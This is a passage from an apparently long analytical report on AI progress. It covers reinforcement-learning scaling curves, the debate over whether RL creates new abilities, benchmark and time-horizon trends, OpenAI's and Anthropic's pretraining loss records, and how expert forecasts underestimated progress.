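R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For example, a model that starts at 30 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 and B equal to 1, would reach 45 per cent at compute M. It would reach 57 per cent with ten times as much compute and just under 60 with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase would add less than 3 points.

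The RL curve is more like the pretraining laws than it looks. When C is much larger than M, the gap between R and the ceiling shrinks approximately as a power law, C^−B, with the ceiling in place of the irreducible loss. The RL curve bends within the experiment, whereas pretraining runs stay well above their floor. Some flattening is unavoidable because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the ceilings here were well below that.

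Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the rest. In the largest test, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to forecast the pass rate at 100,000, and the model's results stayed close to the forecast. This forecast covered only a doubling of compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered an increase of at least 10,000 times.

Their most useful finding is that the ceiling depends on the training method. DeepSeek's published method and several others levelled off below the team's own method, ScaleRL, which had a fitted ceiling of 61 per cent. One of the biggest improvements came from a small change. The software that generates the attempts and the software that adjusts the parameters round numbers slightly differently, so they calculate different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final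 layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. In the finished recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, presumably because other components already compensated for the mismatch, but it still helped a larger model.

Several changes made a model learn more slowly at first but perform better in the end, including letting it write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and using more problems in each batch. A researcher with a small budget would have rejected both of these. A larger model had a much higher performance ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning therefore complement each other. The team built ScaleRL entirely from existing techniques, after testing each one.

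A year later, a Berkeley team tested whether the saturating curve was the right one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the shape Meta reported for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The team then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. A model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on maths and programming levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Forecasts worked well for maths but much less well for programming and planning. The team also showed that both formulas can approximate the same underlying process over a limited range, so a close fit is weak evidence of which one will hold later.

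Developers do not yet have a scaling law for RL that they could use the way OpenAI used its loss curve for GPT-4. Each fit applies to one model, one set of problems and one method, and the performance ceiling changes whenever any of these does.

### Agents that improve during a task

Developers now use reasoning models as agents, which work on a task for hours, run programs and react to the results. An agent can get better at a task without any change to its parameters, because it keeps its files, its notes and the feedback it has received. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, measured this learning in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work, optimisation and games. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each attempted every task three times, working for 12 hours per attempt. Including some longer runs,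 the models worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

The agents submitted work to a hidden grader as they worked, and ByteDance recorded the best score so far. The average of this score across all tasks followed Khatri's curve, with a starting point of zero and time in place of compute. The curve explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variation for every model. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the scores for the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point out of 100.

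The precision is less impressive than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and an average of 134 such curves will be smooth. Individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one task, an agent trying to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them noticeably improved its score. Other S-shaped formulas fitted nearly as well, with errors 2 to 4 per cent larger. The data do rule out steady improvement with the logarithm of time, because that formula's error was almost twice as large.

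Agents given more time may score higher because they learn as they work, or only because they have more chances to get lucky. ByteDance gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with everything wiped in between. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate runs averaged 36.1. So repeated attempts alone explain most of the score, but the agents were also using what they had found out earlier.

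Newer models also improve on their first attempts faster. On 18 tasks where every model's first attempt scored about the same, the gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. ByteDance's fit to the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months. This record is short and covers few tasks. Pretraining was also improving over the same months, so the speedup can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

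### New ability or better use of old ability

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence. In his account of OpenAI's loss record, he writes that other methods are mostly "*harnessing*" it. If he is right, reinforcement learning draws out what the base model could already do, and its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps improving. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may create abilities the base model did not have.

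Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to settle this in 2025 by giving base models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did much better. With hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue's team concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

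An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true at once.

| | Success per attempt, first problem | Success per attempt, second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 55% |

Training made the model eight times better at a single attempt. It also made a rare but valid approach to the second problem a hundred times rarer, so the model no longer reliably finds it in a thousand attempts.

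One reply is that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and this changed the comparison in favour of reinforcement learning. Another reply is that Yue's models had not trained for long enough. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and it then solved problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts.

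Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems. In most cases, especially on maths, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue's team had reported. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the Qwen base model almost never solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests. The effect evidently depends on the model, the training problems and the test, so no single pass@k result can settle the general question.

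They also counted the distinct approaches the Qwen model used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's attempts used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. That could be new ability, but 16 attempts are a small sample. If the base model used an approach 5 per cent of the time, that approach would still be missing from 44 per cent of such samples. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that shifting probability among existing strategies can by itself raise or lower pass@k.

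Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a base model can in principle produce any proof that will ever exist, but calling that an ability is meaningless if the probability is one in 10³⁰⁰. Reinforcement learning can reach such texts in stages. It strengthens a partial success that happens once in a hundred attempts, and the model then more often produces something it would previously have produced once in a million. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess by a process of this kind, so reinforcement learning can create abilities when the problems get harder gradually enough. It is an open question whether the problems used to train language models do so.

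For the small public models in these studies, the evidence mostly favours Pachocki's view. The evidence is much weaker for frontier models, which are trained for far longer on far more varied tasks, and whose developers do not publish pass@k scores from before and after reinforcement learning. Making better use of abilities a model already has can also be a large gain. On the 20-step task described earlier, raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent made success on the whole task 31 times as likely. A user who gets one answer, and cannot tell which of a thousand attempts is right, benefits only from that reliability.

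### How much further it can scale

Toby Ord accepts that reasoning models were a large advance but doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains at the same rate. In a 2025 essay, he measured the slopes on OpenAI's charts for o1 and estimated that raising the AIME score from about 20 to about 80 per cent took about 100 times as much thinking or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also argued that the model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning, because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information and the model may have to write more than 10,000 tokens to get it. In pretraining, it gets a correction from every token.

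His argument about cost is the most worrying for developers. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, so increasing it tenfold was cheap. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent, the arithmetic looks like this:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.04 | |
| 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
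| 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase adds 33% to the total, and the third multiplies it by eight. If each tenfold increase improves ability by the same amount, later gains will require much larger additions to the total than the early ones did.

The cost argument is sound, but the slope comes from one benchmark and one early model, and Ord had to infer the budgets from unlabelled axes. Khatri's results suggest that the slope isn't fixed. Better methods sped up learning and raised the performance ceiling, and a stronger base model needed a sixth of the RL compute to pass a weaker one. Ord's calculation is best read as a forecast of what would happen if developers kept scaling o1's method on the same base model, but they have changed both the method and the base model.

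Ord also estimates that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from writing longer chains of thought. A developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone asks a question. If progress has depended on spending ever more per answer, it will stop when answers become too expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from spending more per answer. A reader of its analysis suggested comparing the cost of running the models with the length of the METR tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. If the cost doubles more slowly than the task length, the models are getting cheaper relative to the people who would otherwise do the work. Spending more on a single answer is then no sign of trouble, because the answer replaces more labour. This reply does not address Ord's point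 about the cost of training.

### What kind of breakthrough it was

GPT-4o and o3 are the best pair of models for judging the size of the advance. In Kaplan's comparison, their pretraining losses were almost equal, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference.

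Two rough estimates suggest that pretraining alone would have taken about three to four years to gain those 22 points, whereas OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. The first estimate uses GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training and scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, pretraining alone would have had to lower the loss by about 0.06 to match o3. Cotra and Denain put the fall in OpenAI's loss at about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so this would have taken nearly three years. The second estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, where o1 and o3 score within 2 points of their scores on Anthropic's index. According to Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning training were gaining 6 points a year on its index, so a 22-point gain would have taken almost four years.

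Both figures come from straight lines fitted to very few points, and the true value could easily be two years or six. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of thinking longer, because o3 does both and the training makes the longer thinking useful. Some of the gain probably came from better data and fine-tuning too. Even allowing for all this, the advance is larger than an ordinary improvement like Muon's 40 per cent.

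Reasoning models count as a breakthrough by the definition used here, mainly because they gave developers two new quantities to scale. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so nearly all of its progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining and from longer thinking. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 also counts as a large shift, if the curve plots ability against pretraining compute. There is no evidence of a better exponent. The pretraining law did not change, and the new curves for reinforcement learning flatten sooner than the old ones.

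The idea was much less of a leap. Cobbe's verifiers, Wei's chains of thought and Zelikman's training loop, STaR, were all public more than two years before o1, and Jones had already measured the trade-off between training and search. Each had produced a solid result on a small problem. STaR got only about 11 per cent on GSM8K with its 6-billion-parameter model, and a reader in 2022 could reasonably have considered it a minor technique. R1-Zero used a method that was hardly more complicated, but its base model could already solve 15.6 per cent of AIME problems. A model trained this way learns only from problems it sometimes gets right, so a model in 2022 would have had far less to learn from.

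## Records of frontier models: slowdowns and accelerations since 2022

GPT-4o and o3 make a fairly clean comparison because their base models were similar. Most frontier models differ in size, data, training method and thinking time at once, and their developers publish few of these details. Outsiders can still plot results against release dates and look for changes of pace. Two changes that stand out are that benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024 and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026.

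### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI designed its capability index, the ECI, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The method resembles the one examiners use to put different exam papers on a common scale. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and the gap between them determines the model's expected result. In a simple version, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. A model one unit higher answers correctly 73 per cent of the time, and a model two units higher 88 per cent. Epoch AI finds the scores that best fit all the known results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

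| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (no reasoning training) | 137.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, rises by 14 points a year. Its line for models without reasoning training rises by 6 points a year. Epoch AI found the April 2024 break by fitting the top score among models of all types, which rose by about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after.

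The acceleration may have begun before reasoning models, since it dates to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Models without reasoning training also gained almost nothing between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The evidence from these models is thin, because GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the speedup could be an accident of curve fitting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It used each curve to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the exercise. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from maths tests, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning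 models and one for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. Epoch AI also warns that the two types of model are not cleanly separate. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

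The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no access to external tools, conditions unlike those in which developers now train their models. The result suggests that the speedup was concentrated in the kinds of work that reinforcement learning trains, but WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to detect a change in the trend.

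### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent horizon, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert takes to do it. METR times people on software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

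METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's later revision of the method, the doubling time for recent models is about three and a half months. At that rate the horizon grows nearly 11-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The size of the speedup depends on which models are included in the fit.

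Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because o3 was already past this easier range, the rapid doublings after it are more impressive.

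The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, it has underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time is shorter.

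Long tasks are also expensive to time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are getting harder to measure. METR now calculates its own index, the MCI, alongside time horizons.

The ECI and the time horizons both depend on people writing new tests as models outgrow the old ones. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that this tends to produce straight lines, because people design benchmarks around what current models find difficult. If so, two indices that agree may share the same fault. Loss on a fixed piece of text avoids this problem.

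### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI had tested its models on its private code for some time before it published any results. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the code "a very good held out" test set because it has never been public. The staff joked that a model is its loss on the company's codebase.

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 models in the November 2026 release. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their graph also shows an unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives the ratio between the two rates as four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

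The individual losses suggest three periods. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 0.08. The loss then barely changed for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5 at 0.876. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3, in February 2026, and notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So in April 2026 OpenAI had roughly returned to the loss it had reached with a larger model 14 months earlier. Most of the improvement beyond GPT-4.5's loss came after that, with the loss falling to about 0.76 by the autumn.

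The factor of seven therefore compares 2026 with a long, mostly flat period. It also rests on fewer independent observations than the 13 dots on the chart. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because they share a base model or nearly do, so several dots like these count as one pretraining run.

### What steady scaling would predict

If compute grows steadily, the loss should fall more slowly each year, because in the law with a floor, multiplying compute by a constant factor removes a constant percentage of the reducible loss. Suppose the reducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.40, the exponent is a sixth, as in Liu's theory, and compute grows fourfold every year. The reducible loss then falls by 21 per cent a year, which is 0.083 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.052 in the third. Steady improvements in methods act like extra compute, so they also reduce the loss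 by less each year.

Loss may fall faster because the company increased compute or improved its methods more quickly than before. Effective compute combines the two by measuring how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. The amount of effective compute separating GPT-4.5, at 0.876, from a model at 0.76 depends on the loss floor, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

| Assumed law | Effective compute needed to go from 0.876 to 0.76 |
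|---|---|
| Floor of 0.3, exponent of a sixth | 4 times |
| Floor of 0.5, exponent of a sixth | 9 times |
| Floor of 0.6, exponent of a sixth | 26 times |
| No floor, exponent of 0.05 | 17 times |

These are large increases for the few months after February 2026. But over the roughly 20 months since GPT-4.5, a ninefold increase works out to less than fourfold a year, which is not an extraordinary pace.

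### Catching up, or a better curve

gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks public information explains most of the jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely believed that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then quickly trained several larger models on computers it already had. There were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the length of a company's largest runs at three or four. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

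GPT-4.5 provides a rough test of the four laws in the table. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that, by the company's convention, each whole number in the GPT series meant a hundredfold increase, so half a number should mean about a tenfold increase. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute and no better methods, the laws predict that its loss would fall from 0.91 to between 0.72 and 0.81. It fell only to 0.876, as we would expect if the scale-up had failed. If GPT-4.5 had gone to plan, its loss would have been about 0.76.

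The staff also said that loss had continued to fall predictably with scale, so the same numbers could also mean that GPT-4.5 was not a failure and the curve for OpenAI's code is just very shallow. A pure power law drawn through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 has an exponent of about 0.017, which means that getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take more than 5,000 times as much compute. Nobody could have built that much in 20 months, so in that case OpenAI must have found methods better by enough to meet this report's definition of a breakthrough.

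The same three losses are consistent with a company either catching up after a bad run or discovering a far better way to train. The first explanation seems more likely, because an exponent of 0.017 is only a third of what Kaplan's team measured and gw's account has some independent support. But that explanation depends on one model whose compute OpenAI has never disclosed.

### Faults in the yardstick

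Some of the pattern may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would have been 0.861 with the old ones, an improvement over GPT-4 of about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. Such an error would make progress in the flat years look smaller than it was, but it would not explain why the loss fell in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

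Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. The small size of the test set is probably not the main problem, because all the models predict the same passages, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all in much the same way. The age of the training data could matter more. Programming libraries change, and a model trained on text from 2026 has seen more code that resembles the company's recent work than GPT-3.5 had. Ivanov avoided this problem by testing open models only on text written after all of them had finished training.

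Ivanov's comparison of code with web pages also makes it less likely that OpenAI's newer models do well only because they trained on more code, but it can't rule out that one company greatly increased the share of code in its training data in one year. Raschka regards choosing how much code to include as an ordinary part of pretraining research. A model trained on more code would be better at programming, but its lower loss would exaggerate how much it had improved at everything else.

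OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by publishing its models' losses on several kinds of recent text, measured per character instead of per token.

### Why the benchmark indices did not bend in 2026

Benchmark scores did not rise any faster in 2026, although they should have if OpenAI's base models improved so quickly that year. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add more than 50 points a year. Epoch AI's top score rose by 6 points between February and June 2026, a normal pace for the period since 2024, and none of the models it had scored from the following weeks did better.

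Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll reports it, models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. Models can write at length on the ECI and METR's MCI, so a company can raise its scores by training models to reason better even if the loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress would have come mainly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025, with pretraining contributing more in 2026 and total progress staying fairly steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

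This explanation fits GPT-4o and o3 very well. For 2026 it requires gains from reasoning to have slowed, by coincidence, at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by about the right amount. That is possible because reinforcement learning had become a large part of the training budget and was harder to keep scaling up. But there are more ordinary explanations. The exchange rate comes from a single pair of models and may have been much lower by 2026. Developers may also need time to build good reasoning training on top of a new base model, and the indices could bend later.

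METR could help separate these possibilities by scoring every model again with a strict limit on the number of tokens it may write. If the note is right, scores under the limit should follow the loss more closely, with little progress in 2024 and 2025 and a sharp rise in 2026.

### Anthropic's records

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. METR examined it and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the preceding years, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

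Anthropic did not have OpenAI's delay and shows a smaller break in its trend, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's acceleration was recovery from that delay. But Anthropic's loss still appears to have started falling a little faster, and gw's explanation for OpenAI cannot account for that.

A month earlier, METR had reported on Anthropic's progress after interviewing staff and seeing internal figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,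 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speedup.

The public evidence for acceleration is a graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the larger Mythos model, with the same pace before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes that harder to believe. dprkay redrew the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The distinction matters because a bigger model raises the score once, while faster research would keep raising it. dprkay also points out that the error bars are large enough that the change in slope could be noise, and that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes gave hiring as a main cause of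 faster progress.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024. In this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, because reasoning models put the company ahead and made its record almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. People credited coding agents for the later acceleration but not the earlier one, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic reached a year after OpenAI.

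Epoch AI's published scores are consistent with one break at each company.

| Company | Models compared | Dates | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2024 to July 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

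These rates depend heavily on which models are compared. Comparing GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's expensive versions, gives 21 points a year for October 2025 to April 2026, which would be a second break at OpenAI. Each recent score also has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, so Anthropic's last figure could be anywhere between about 16 and 30.

In a passage of its report that dprkay quotes, METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is a possible answer to nostalgebraist, but it doesn't exclude a late expansion of reinforcement learning, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total keeps growing at its old rate.

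Anthropic's loss curve is a stronger objection. Reinforcement learning happens after the base model is trained, so it can't lower that model's loss. If the loss really did fall faster in 2026, something besides reinforcement learning also sped up Anthropic's progress, perhaps AI assistance, a larger staff or simply a bigger model. Anthropic had also been selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to suppose that its serious investment in reinforcement learning came much later. The late-arrival explanation is still a good one for the benchmark scores alone. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break, its scores should settle into a new straight line, whereas if AI assistance caused it, they should keep bending upwards and OpenAI's should start to do the same.

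### The missing compute figures

Most of these disputes would shrink if the companies published each model's training compute. Under the law with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of a sixth, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 15 times the effective compute. If OpenAI used 15 times GPT-4's compute, the new model falls on the old curve, and three and a half years of research did not improve pretraining. If it used 3 times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of 5. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, but no published data support this.

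Analysts need separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, not just the total, to check nostalgebraist's account. They also need the date each base model finished training, because a company may hold a model back for months or release several from one base. To tell whether a new method shifted the curve or made it steeper, they need more than one run per method, because a single point doesn't determine a slope.

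OpenAI almost certainly has the data to answer that last question. It forecast GPT-4's loss from a series of much smaller models trained by the same method, and a company that plans expensive runs has strong reason to keep training such series. Publishing the losses from two series, one trained with GPT-4's method and one with the latest, would reveal both the shift and the slope without disclosing the size of any product. It would also give competitors a good idea of how much there was to discover. Anthropic cited a similar concern to explain its cuts to METR's report, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

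## Forecasts and surveys: how often experts were surprised

Most people who forecast AI progress know much less than METR's staff learned at Anthropic, and have to guess from published scores and release dates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and people often cite this as a reason to expect more surprises. Because it is easy to say afterwards that everyone was surprised, a fair test of that claim uses forecasts written down beforehand, with a date or a probability, and includes those that overestimated progress.

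### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's group. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022. On the day the forecasts came due, Google announced a score of 50.3 per cent.

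Google's model, Minerva, was PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt it scored 33.6 per cent, still more than double the forecast. Researchers published chain-of-thought prompting and this kind of voting in early 2022, so the forecasters would have had to anticipate new methods as well as larger models.

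They also expected 57 per cent on MMLU, but the best model reached 68. According to *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the results, both outcomes were far out in the tails of the forecasts. Video recognition improved a little faster than expected, while progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly classify pictures altered to fool them. If the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside those ranges would have been about 5 per cent.

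Steinhardt checked whether the contest had attracted poor forecasters. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The actual 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too bold himself, and at least one person had told his own group that MATH was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

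Forecasters had a second chance in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Minerva's result was public well before the tournament ended. The 169 participants were either experts in the subjects covered or superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities they assigned to outcomes that later occurred.

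| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because a better language model raises all four scores together. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but this treats the outcomes as independent and so makes the error look worse than it was.

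In early 2022 Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025 at 16 per cent or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it below 8 per cent. Yudkowsky won their well-known bet on the question, but his side of it did not require him to think gold was likely.

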